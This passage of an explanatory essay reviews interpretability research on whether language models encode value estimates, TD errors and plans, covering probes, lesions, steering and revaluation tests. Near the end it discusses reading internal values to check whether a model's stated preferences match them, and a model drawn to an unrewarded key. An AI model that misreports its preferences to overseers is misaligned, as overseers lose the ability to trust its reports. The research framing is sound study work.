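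A second pair of prompts can distinguish Q-values from a record of recent scores. These prompts differ in the reward at the orange, but the final choice is still at the apple. The Q-values at the apple do not depend on the orange's reward, so a feature for those values should stay the same, and swapping it should have no effect. A feature that tracks recent scores would differ between the prompts.

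Repeating the swap at every block and at the words for earlier states, actions and points would show which blocks and words carry information about the reward to the model's choice. Demircan and colleagues suggest path patching, a finer version of this method, for finding TD circuits. It changes only what one component receives from another, so an investigator could cut the link between the next state's value and the estimate for the action that led there.

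## Value signals in models that reason in text

A language model that works through a mathematics problem may write hundreds of tokens before anyone scores the answer. The definitions from the small games still apply. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the state value is

V(s) = P(the model's final answer will be correct, given the text so far)

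Writing token a always leads to the same next state, so Q(s, a) is the value V of the state after a. If a half-finished solution has a 60 per cent chance of success, its state value is 0.6. If writing "Factor" next would raise that chance to 75 per cent and writing "Expand" would lower it to 40 per cent, the Q-values of the two words are 0.75 and 0.4. Three studies from 2026 report signals like V in the activations of models that reason in text, but none searched directly for Q-values.

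### Value, confidence and difficulty

When the only reward is 1 point for a correct answer, the state value equals the probability of being correct, so a value estimate and well-calibrated confidence are the same number. They differ when the reward varies between problems. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem worth 1 point and a 40 per cent chance of solving one worth 5 points. Its confidence should be higher on the first problem, but a value signal should be higher on the second, because the values are 0.9 and 2.0. None of the three studies varies the reward in this way.

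Difficulty is easier to separate from value, because a problem's difficulty stays the same while the model's chance of solving it changes. For example, the value falls if the model makes a mistake in the third line. An investigator can therefore separate the two by comparing several points in one solution, or several attempts at the same problem. Comparing different problems doesn't work, because a model is less likely to solve harder ones.

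### Predicting success from activations

For *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) recorded activations while models solved problems. They trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units to predict V from the activations at one block. The training used TD learning, so at each token it minimised the square of

δ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

with γ at 0.99999, and at the end of the answer it minimised the square of the reward minus the last estimate. This TD learning happens in the probe. Even a perfect probe would not show that the model's own values are TD-learned.

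Xu and colleagues chose TD learning because a probe trained directly on final results could rely on fixed properties of the question. But a TD-trained probe can use those properties too, because they predict V.

They then ranked the coordinates of the residual stream by the total size of the probe's weights on them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe's predictions before the first token of the answer hardly got worse when less than 1 per cent of the coordinates remained. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons. The table compares them with a very simple predictor, question length, on mathematics problems (MATH500) and science questions (ARC). The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

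| Model | MATH500, value neurons | MATH500, question length | ARC, value neurons | ARC, question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The average AUC is 0.67 for value neurons and 0.62 for question length. The difference is small, and the comparison slightly favours the value neurons because Xu and colleagues used the number of neurons that gave the best AUC. The activations also come from blocks 2 to 4, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal could come from surface properties of the question. A useful test would measure how well value neurons predict success among questions of equal length.

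On another set of mathematics problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of a finished answer. The model has much more information by then, because its context contains the whole solution, including any signs that something went wrong.

Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors. They divided solutions into paragraphs, estimated V at each boundary from the success rate of several fresh completions, and trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changed V. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes, averaged across blocks, was 0.28 when they counted only changes larger than 0.3. It was 0.15 when they included changes down to 0.1. Both correlations are weak, although noise in the estimates of V would lower them.

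The probe was still useful for choosing between possible next paragraphs. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates at each step and kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when choosing at random among the four and 67.3 per cent when choosing by the model's own probability that a candidate was correct. All four candidates start from the same state, so ranking them by TD error gives the same order as ranking them by Q-value, with a whole paragraph as the action. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to Q-values. But an external search program compares the candidates, so the result shows that information about their values can be decoded, not that the model compares them itself.

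In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) predicted success to get a baseline for reinforcement learning. Training is more stable if the trainer subtracts a baseline from each reward, so that success on an easy problem counts for less than success on a hard one. A good baseline is V at the start of the problem. Trainers usually estimate it from many attempts at the same problem or with a second network as large as the model.

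Choi and colleagues used linear regression instead, training it to predict the success rate of other attempts at the same problem. Its inputs were the average activations over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, plus the model's average uncertainty about its next token. During reinforcement learning, they computed the baseline for each attempt from the activations of a second, independent attempt, because a baseline that depended on the attempt itself would bias the training.

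Qwen3-4B then averaged 58.10 on 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.75 with DAPO, a method that compares eight attempts per problem, and 56.42 when the other attempt's reward served directly as the baseline. The activations therefore contain enough information about V to improve training. But the regression learns to predict how easy a problem is for this model, and that target is the same for every attempt, whether or not the current attempt is going well. Choi and colleagues also attribute the predictions to problem difficulty and the model's uncertainty. The study doesn't test whether the model uses the signal while solving a problem.

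### Lesions of value neurons

To test whether models use value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one block at a time. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, which solved 75.2 per cent of MATH500 with no neurons zeroed. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random, by a probe trained on next-token prediction, or by Wanda, a pruning method that identifies influential weights. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each case.

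| Block | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

The model clearly depends on these neurons, but the damage looks too great to be explained by the loss of a value estimate. A model that could no longer judge its chances of success might persist with bad approaches or miss its mistakes, but it should still solve many easy problems. The accuracy of 1.2 per cent suggests that the lesion disrupted something more basic, as happened when Pan and colleagues zeroed an uncertainty feature and their model began making invalid moves.

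Xu and colleagues argue that the neurons are specific to reward because lesions in block 2 hurt reasoning much more than factual recall. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another. However, reasoning usually requires much longer answers, which give any damage more chances to cause an error. If a lesion gave each token a 1 in 500 chance of ruining the answer, 98 per cent of 10-token answers would survive but only 37 per cent of 500-token solutions. A long task that requires no judgement of success, such as copying a passage, would be a better control.

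Xu and colleagues describe the lesions as preliminary and name two problems. Probes trained on different sets of solutions might select different neurons, in which case the lesion would depend partly on the sample. The selected neurons might also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and zeroing such coordinates can cause damage whatever they encode. For comparison, they lesioned several kinds of known outlier in block 2. The most damaging of these lesions reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8 per cent, while lesioning value neurons reduced it to 37.0 per cent. Overlap with outliers is therefore a less likely explanation in block 2, but the most severe damage occurred in blocks 3 and 5. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not give its results.

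*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models, found that the effects of lesioning language-specific neurons depended on the sample and on the method of choosing the neurons. By contrast, linear probes for the latitude and longitude of cities gave consistent results in all 17 models. The audit doesn't cover value neurons, but lesioning them involves the same kinds of choices, so the results may be similarly unstable.

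### A direction from guessing games

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) starts from a task with feedback in the prompt, as Demircan and colleagues did. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The player receives +1 for each rewrite that satisfies the rule and −1 for each that doesn't. At some point the player works out the rule and follows it from then on.

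Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations and took the first paragraph after the discovery. Their value axis is the average activation after the word or mark that satisfied the rule, minus the average before it. At blocks 21 and 22, the axis distinguished tokens before and after that point with an AUC above 0.95 for rules they had not used to build it.

This contrast does not clearly isolate value. Before the player writes the dash, it has stated the rule in its reasoning and is about to follow it, so its expected reward is close to +1 both before and after the dash. Writing the dash meets the requirement, and tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph. The axis could therefore represent completion or position as well as expected reward, and the test on new rules has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction may capture spurious components.

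The axis generalises beyond the game. Qwen3-8B solved 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and was then asked whether its answer was correct. Activations just before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUC above 0.75. Solutions containing phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" scored lower on the axis, and the score fell sharply just before the model changed course. This drop within a solution is evidence against the axis being a fixed measure of difficulty, and is what one would expect if it tracked confidence.

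The results on code fit less well with the idea that the axis tracks the probability of success. Correct programs scored higher on the axis than damaged versions of the same programs. The largest differences came from shuffling the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and from replacing variable names with single letters (0.69). Renaming variables consistently doesn't change what a program does, yet it had a larger effect than real bugs. The axis may partly reflect how orderly the code looks.

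Jiang and colleagues also steered the model by adding multiples of the axis to its activations at block 21. Steering upwards made the model more likely to call its answer correct, made it less likely to backtrack, and led to code with fewer comments. Steering downwards had the opposite effects. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, steering upwards made "yes" less likely, so the axis does more than make the model say "yes". This is evidence that the model uses the axis in reporting confidence and in determining whether to continue.

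Another experiment suggests that the axis is more than a calibrated estimate of success. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to make 50 versions of the model, each preferring a different word. Some of these versions wrote less explanation in their code when instructed to use their preferred word in variable names. A variable's name doesn't affect whether the program works, so training on preferences appears to have changed the signal itself.

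However, the signal does not behave like a Q-value. After DPO, the models chose the preferred word 88 per cent of the time, but it scored higher than the alternatives on the axis in only 36.2 per cent of cases. Increasing activation along the axis at the word's position in the list of options didn't make the original model choose it more often. A second direction, which contrasts whole paragraphs before and after the player's first success, did raise the rate, from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues interpret that direction as representing how good something is, and the value axis as representing confidence in what the model is already doing. The second direction would be a better place to start looking for action values.

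### What reinforcement learning contributed

If these signals came from reinforcement learning, finding them would be weak evidence about models trained only to predict text. The model in Xu and colleagues' lesion experiments had been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so they compared its value neurons with those of its base model, Qwen-2.5-7B. About 44 per cent of the top 1 per cent of neurons were the same in both models, whereas chance would give about 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore probably did not create the selection from nothing. But neurons with large activations would also tend to survive fine-tuning, so the overlap doesn't prove that the shared neurons encode value in both models.

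Jiang and colleagues leave open whether pretraining or later training produced the value axis. They found it without training Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning themselves, and they don't say whether the model's developers had done so. Later training evidently affected the signal. When user prompts were ranked by their value in the finished model, requests to extract information from a text made up 33 per cent of the top quarter and none of the bottom quarter. The base model showed no such trend. In related work, Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov (2026) describe a "functional welfare axis" that reinforcement learning recruits. According to Jiang and colleagues, steering along that axis also changes backtracking and stated confidence.

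Choi and colleagues found that their regression worked before reinforcement learning and stayed accurate during it. But their starting models had already been trained further after pretraining. One was a version of OLMo 3 trained with DPO, and two had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. So the study can't show whether pretraining alone would produce the signal.

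### Output logits as Q-values

Some researchers argue that a language model's logits, the scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities, are already Q-values. If so, there would be no need to search the model's activations for them. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude that every language model is the optimal "soft" Q-function for some reward.

"Soft" refers to a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. In a given state, the agent chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

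Σ π(a)Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) ln π(a)

where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, raising one means lowering another. At the maximum, no such shift can help, which requires Q(a) − τ ln π(a) to be the same for every action. If V stands for this common amount, then

ln π(a) = (Q(a) − V) / τ

and, since the probabilities sum to 1,

V = τ ln Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

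Here V is a soft state value, which includes the bonus for randomness, and the Q-values include future bonuses. Rafailov and colleagues also include a penalty for departing from a reference model, but the argument is the same without it.

Suppose a model picks Left with probability 0.8 and Right with probability 0.2. All of these numbers satisfy the identity exactly:

| Source of the numbers | τ | Q(Left) | Q(Right) | V |
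|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of 1.39 and 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.61 |
| The same logits plus 100 | 1 | 101.39 | 100 | 101.61 |
| Q-values at the start of the two-step game | 2.14 | 7.92 | 4.95 | 8.40 |
| Logarithms of 8 past Lefts and 2 past Rights | 1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

As in the earlier log-odds formula, the probabilities determine only the difference between the Q-values, divided by τ, which is 1.39 in every row. They don't determine τ or V. The last row could come from a model that ignores points and chooses each action as often as it appeared in the prompt. Its "Q-values" are logarithms of counts, and they fit the identity as well as the game's real Q-values do.

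Any policy that gives every action some probability can be written in this form, because one can choose any τ, and any V for each state, and define Q(a) as V + τ ln π(a). There is also always a reward that makes the policy optimal. For example, if V is 0 everywhere, the reward for each token is τ ln π(a), which is higher for tokens that the model gives more probability. The identity alone is therefore not evidence that the model estimates anything about the future.

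The next-token probabilities also provide no information about the state value V, which the three 2026 studies looked for. Adding the same amount to every logit changes V without changing any probability, so a model could give the same next-token probabilities whether it was about to solve the problem or fail. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the log-probability of the most likely first token had an average AUC of 0.48 for predicting success, no better than guessing.

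The identity can even produce an apparent TD error. Without discounting, Q equals the reward plus the next state's value, so

τ ln π(a) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side has the form of a TD error, and the left-hand side is the log-probability of the chosen token. An investigator who calculates values from a model's logits and then finds a feature that tracks the TD errors of those values may therefore only have found a feature that tracks how predictable the token was. Demircan and colleagues avoid this problem because their values come from a separate learner and the game's points.

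Later work makes stronger claims about ordinary pretraining. *LC-ERD* (2026) offers a proof that logits from next-token training are soft Q-functions and that one can recover a reward from them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier proof that assumes the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Under that assumption, the recovered reward is one for which writing such text is optimal, and it may be unrelated to the points in a game in the prompt.

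Next-token training also does little to make the implied values consistent from one token to the next, because it never compares the logit offsets at different positions. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) derives a method that adds a TD term to ordinary next-token training. *Q-SFT* (2024) describes value learning as very different from next-token prediction and as usually requiring new outputs on the language model.

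Training can make a model's logits genuine Q-values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses Q-learning to train a model's logits to find paths through a graph, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for illegal steps. DPO is an intermediate case. Rafailov and colleagues show that it fits a reward for each token to people's preferences between whole responses, so the implied values depend on those preferences as well as on the model's own probabilities.

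An investigator can test the identity in a model trained on text by fixing the reward in advance. In the two-step game, the apple offers 2 or 8 points and the orange 0 or 5. If a model that has learned these rewards picks Right at the apple 95 per cent of the time, its temperature is about 2. The soft state values are then about 8.10 for the apple and 5.16 for the orange, so a soft-optimal player with a discount factor of 0.99 should pick Left at the start about 81 per cent of the time. A myopic player with the same temperature would pick it 50 per cent of the time. A result near 81 per cent would show that the model's choices across the two steps are consistent with Q-values for the game's points. Establishing whether the network computes those values internally would still require evidence from its activations.

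## What Q-values inside a model would show about planning

Even if Llama's Q-values were shown to be decodable, used and TD-learned, it would still be unclear whether Llama plans. A Q-value estimates future reward, but an agent can learn it entirely from past rounds and store it as a single number. Evidence of planning has to come from how the agent arrives at that number when it chooses an action.

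### Stored values and lookahead

At the start of the two-step game, a trained Q-learner compares two stored numbers, 7.92 for Left and 4.95 for Right, and picks Left without using any information about apples, oranges or later picks. A planner instead stores the rules, including where each first pick leads and how many points each final pick earns. To choose, it follows all four paths, finds the best one and also picks Left. Its calculation produces the same two numbers, so finding them inside an agent doesn't show which method produced them.

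Psychologists call the planner's method model-based and the Q-learner's model-free, where "model" means knowledge of the task's rules. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the trade-off between them. Lookahead takes a lot of computation because the number of paths grows with every step. With two actions in each state, looking ten steps ahead means considering 1,024 paths. Comparing stored values takes the same effort however distant the rewards are, but the values go out of date when the task changes.

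Llama does all its learning and choosing while it processes the prompt, so the distinction between stored values and lookahead is less obvious. Llama could compute a Q-value at earlier words and retrieve it at "pick", or it could look ahead at "pick" and compute the value there from the transitions and rewards in the prompt. Decoding a Q-value at "pick" doesn't show which of these happened.

A comment on an online forum presented the Demircan result as mechanistic evidence that language models perform internal search and optimisation in context. The optimisation claim is reasonable, because if Llama did Q-learning while processing a prompt, it would be optimising for a score that exists only in that prompt. But that claim depends on whether the TD features work as an error signal, which the lesions leave uncertain.

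Whether the model searches is a separate question. An agent that searches generates several possible futures and compares them before it acts, which plain Q-learning never does. The maximum in the Q-learning update rule only compares the stored values of actions in a state the agent has already reached. Stronger evidence that Llama's values are TD-learned would therefore make search a less likely explanation of its choices.

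### Revaluation tests

Psychologists distinguish stored values from lookahead by changing the end of a task without letting the subject replay the beginning. Russek and colleagues trace the idea to Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. They then see the sequences again from the second picture, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures, which they have not seen since the change.

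The same test works for the two-step game with an extra stage. Suppose Left leads to the apple, then a red door, then 8 points, while Right leads to the orange, then a blue door, then 5 points. The only choice is at the start, where Left is worth 0.99² × 8 = 7.84 and Right is worth 4.90.

Once the player has learned this, several rounds start at the apple or the orange. In the reward version, the red door now gives 5 points and the blue door gives 8. In the transition version, the doors keep their points, but the apple now leads to the blue door and the orange to the red door. Either way, Right is now worth 7.84 and Left 4.90. The player then returns to the start and chooses.

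| | Values of Left and Right after the reward change | Choice | Values of Left and Right after the transition change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4.90, 7.84 | Right | 4.90, 7.84 | Right |
| Q-learner | 7.84, 4.90 | Left | 7.84, 4.90 | Left |
| Successor-representation learner | 4.90, 7.84 | Right | 7.84, 4.90 | Left |

The planner recalculates both paths with the new rules. The Q-learner's estimates for the start haven't changed, because it updates them only when it plays from the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, picking Left once more would lower the estimate for Left only to 7.55.

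The successor-representation learner stores expected visits and rewards separately. As *Reward Bases* explains, multiplying the two gives the value:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

For Left, the learner expects 0.98 discounted visits to the red door. When that door's reward drops to 5, the value of Left immediately becomes 0.98 × 5 = 4.90. But after the transition change, the learner still expects Left to lead to the red door, so it values Left at 7.84. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that Momennejad and others found that people have this kind of difficulty with changed transitions.

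Russek and colleagues stress that the predicted difference is categorical and does not depend on learning speed. A planner can choose correctly on the first test, whereas a Q-learner must first replay the path from the start.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a Q-learner that replays old transitions from memory can also pass. If it replays the step from the start to the apple after the change, it will correct its estimate for Left. Russek and colleagues note that, with enough replay, stored values can match a planner's. This matters for Llama because its attention at the final "pick" can reach every earlier transition in the prompt. The Q-learner that Demircan and colleagues fitted to Llama already averages errors over several past transitions. A transformer that repeats TD updates from block to block could also revalue Left without tracing a path from the current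 choice.

A planner can also look like a successor-representation learner if it learns transitions more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the door game, this planner would switch to Right after a reward change once it had seen one round from each fruit. After a transition change, one round from each fruit would still leave it giving the apple a 70 per cent chance of leading to the red door, so it would stay with Left until it had seen a second round from each. An investigator should therefore vary the number of rounds after the change.

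She should also include changes that shouldn't affect Llama's choice, such as raising the red door's reward from 8 to 9. If Llama switches to Right after that too, it may simply be avoiding whatever changed.

The same prompts could test a Q-value feature. If the feature for Left falls at the first test choice by an amount equivalent to a drop from 7.84 to 4.90, plain Q-learning did not produce the value. Demircan and colleagues changed rewards and transitions midway through some runs, but those runs always continued from the first choice, so they can't serve as a revaluation test.

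### Why the human two-step task used chance

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, tested for lookahead on every trial instead of once at the end. They gave 17 people 201 trials each. Each trial began with a choice between two options. One led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options with different chances of winning money. These chances drifted between 25 and 75 per cent, so people had to keep learning.

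The informative trials are those where an unlikely transition ends in a win. Suppose a player makes the choice that usually leads to pink, lands on blue, and wins. A player who repeats whatever led to a reward will make the same first choice again. But a planner has learned that something on the blue screen is good, and the *other* first choice is the better way to get there. If the best option on each screen was worth 0.5 and the win raises the blue one to 0.7, the two first choices are now worth

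usually pink: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

usually blue: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

The planner therefore switches.

People used both methods. They tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that mixed the two methods, the median weight was 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum. Researchers had associated the prediction-error signal there with model-free learning, but the analysis fit the data better when it included model-based predictions. A signal that resembles a TD error can therefore reflect lookahead, so finding a TD feature in Llama would not rule out lookahead.

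Llama's version has one starting state and no chance transitions, so this conflict never arises. A high score after picking Left raises the value of Left for both a planner and a Q-learner, and they differ only in how quickly they respond. But Daw and colleagues' model-free learner can also reinforce the first choice directly with the final reward, without waiting for the second stage's value to pass back. With a high learning rate, it would abandon Left after a single bad score, as a planner would, so a quick switch by Llama would not show lookahead.

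A task with deterministic transitions can still distinguish planning from Q-learning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes a task by Doll and others with two starting states, whose actions lead to the same two second-stage states. In a fruit version, some episodes would start in a forest and others on a beach. After reaching the apple from the forest and earning 8 points, a planner that next starts on the beach will pick the action that leads to the apple. A Q-learner has separate values for the beach, which the win in the forest doesn't change.

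Kool and colleagues found in simulations that a model-free learner was also slightly more likely to return to the rewarded state from the other start, because it had often learned from both starts that this state was good. They therefore recommend fitting learning models to the whole history of choices. They also found that planning earned practically no extra reward in the original Daw task across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness. A high score in a two-step task is thus poor evidence of planning, so investigators have to look at the pattern of choices.

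### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers can also look for the plan itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a badly placed box can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It learned from 250 million moves by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in simulator of the game.

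Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To find plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. Each probe used 32 activations at that square and far outperformed a probe that used the board itself. The probe's predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

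When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate. A stored list of values would not be expected to improve while the board stayed the same. In individual puzzles, the agent also appeared to drop a blocked route and find another. These examples are the main evidence that it evaluates its plans, but they are less systematic than the rest of the study.

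The interventions used 200 levels built with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 built with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Each intervention added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of movement to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control interventions added random vectors of similar length.

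| Network layer | Walking route, probe directions (%) | Walking route, random (%) | Pushing route, probe directions (%) | Pushing route, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random results for walking had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random directions evidently also drove the agent off the short route. The probe's directions worked much more reliably. Their success is stronger evidence than a lesion that lowers a score, because Bush and colleagues specified in advance which route the agent should take.

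The decoded quantities describe what the agent will do and where the boxes will go, but not how good that is, so none of them is a Q-value. An investigator could try a similar test on Llama by training a probe at the first "pick", before Llama has chosen anything, to predict which action it would take at the apple. She would then push the activations towards Left at the apple, which earns only 2 points. A Q-learner would still pick Left at the start, but an agent that evaluates its plan should now pick Right, because going to the apple would be worth 1.98 and going to the orange 4.95.

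### Maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in text before it acts. The model received the whole maze as text, with sizes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and moved towards a goal one step at a time. The researchers recorded its activations at formatting tokens just before and just after the reasoning.

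To decode a map, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations and a cell's coordinates whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A probe with 1,024 hidden units was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent at best. It usually labelled the goal cell correctly but gave neighbouring cells the same label, so the maps were blurred. Its single best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

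A linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent, and Arghal and colleagues conclude from this that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But their probe could hardly have succeeded whatever the activations contain, because it adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates and so can't mark one cell as the goal and all the cells around it as open. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

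On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real one. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often had the wrong map but chose moves that were right for that map. Some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance, though, so this figure should be compared with the same figure for maps decoded from other mazes. Having a map also doesn't imply planning, since Fang and Rajan's maze network seemed to use its map only to work out the direction of the goal.

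To decode plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the first five 7.3 per cent of the time. With activations from after the reasoning, first-move accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent, but sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the wider layout towards the next move.

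Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is a very weak baseline because paths through a maze are far from random. A decoder that predicted the first move with 41.5 per cent accuracy and each later move with 65 per cent accuracy would get all five right 7.4 per cent of the time. The rough direction of the goal might be enough information to achieve that. A better baseline would predict the moves from the decoded positions of the agent and the goal.

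The interventions were much less successful than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues swapped in activations from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every block at once, at the tokens for the maze or at the token just before the move. Changing a single block at the formatting tokens, where the probes had found the maps, had no effect. The study therefore doesn't show that the model uses the maps decoded there.

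### Uses and limits of a Q-value readout

Suppose a readout predicted Q-values in new games, outperformed its controls and shifted the model's choices by the predicted amounts. It would have several uses even if it did not settle whether the model plans.

Q-values inside a model could show how it ranks the actions it doesn't take. If a model picks Left 95 per cent of the time, Right may be much worse, or it may be almost as good and the model may just tend to repeat itself. Q-values of 7.9 for Left and 7.8 for Right would suggest a habit, while 7.9 for Left and 2 for Right would suggest a real difference in value.

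It could also measure how far ahead a model weighs reward. Demircan and colleagues fixed the discount factor at 0.99 and compared it only with 0, so their results don't show how quickly a reward loses value for Llama as it moves further away. An investigator could place the same reward one, two and three steps away and record the readings f₁, f₂ and f₃. If the value shrinks by the same factor at each step, then

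γ = (f₂ − f₃) / (f₁ − f₂)

The subtraction and division remove the readout's unknown offset and scale. Readings of 5, 4 and 3.5 would give a discount factor of 0.5. When γ is close to 1, the differences are too small to measure reliably, so she should use longer delays. With delays of 1, 51 and 101 steps, the same ratio gives γ⁵⁰, which is about 0.61 if γ is 0.99.

Finally, she could ask the model which action it prefers and compare the answer with the readout. A mismatch would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove that the model had misreported its preference, because a signal related to value may not determine the model's choice. Jiang and colleagues found that their value axis often disagreed with the choices of models they had trained to prefer particular words.

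All these uses depend on a known reward. The investigator calibrates the readout with a game's points, but an ordinary conversation has no points to check it against. The readout would still produce a number, because it does so for any activation vector, but that number might be meaningless.

Even in a game, a model may be attracted to things other than the official reward. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some mazes, and GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts. In these mazes, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. A readout calibrated only on the reward for reaching the goal could miss this attraction.

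A Q-value also doesn't identify the goal. Left at the start has a Q-value of 7.92 if taking Right at the apple earns 8 points, but it would have the same Q-value if reaching the apple earned 7.92 points and nothing followed. Reading the Q-values at every choice could distinguish these cases, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives the reward. Those readings still wouldn't show why the reward affects the model's choices, because Llama could compute the same Q-values whether it was pursuing points, following the prompt's instruction to collect them, or predicting how a skilled player would continue the text.

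Watching an agent's behaviour in more environments helps identify its goal only up to a point. Arghal and colleagues cite an earlier result that an observer who can design the environments can, in principle, identify the goal. But the result assumes that the agent maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, which they consider unlikely for language models.
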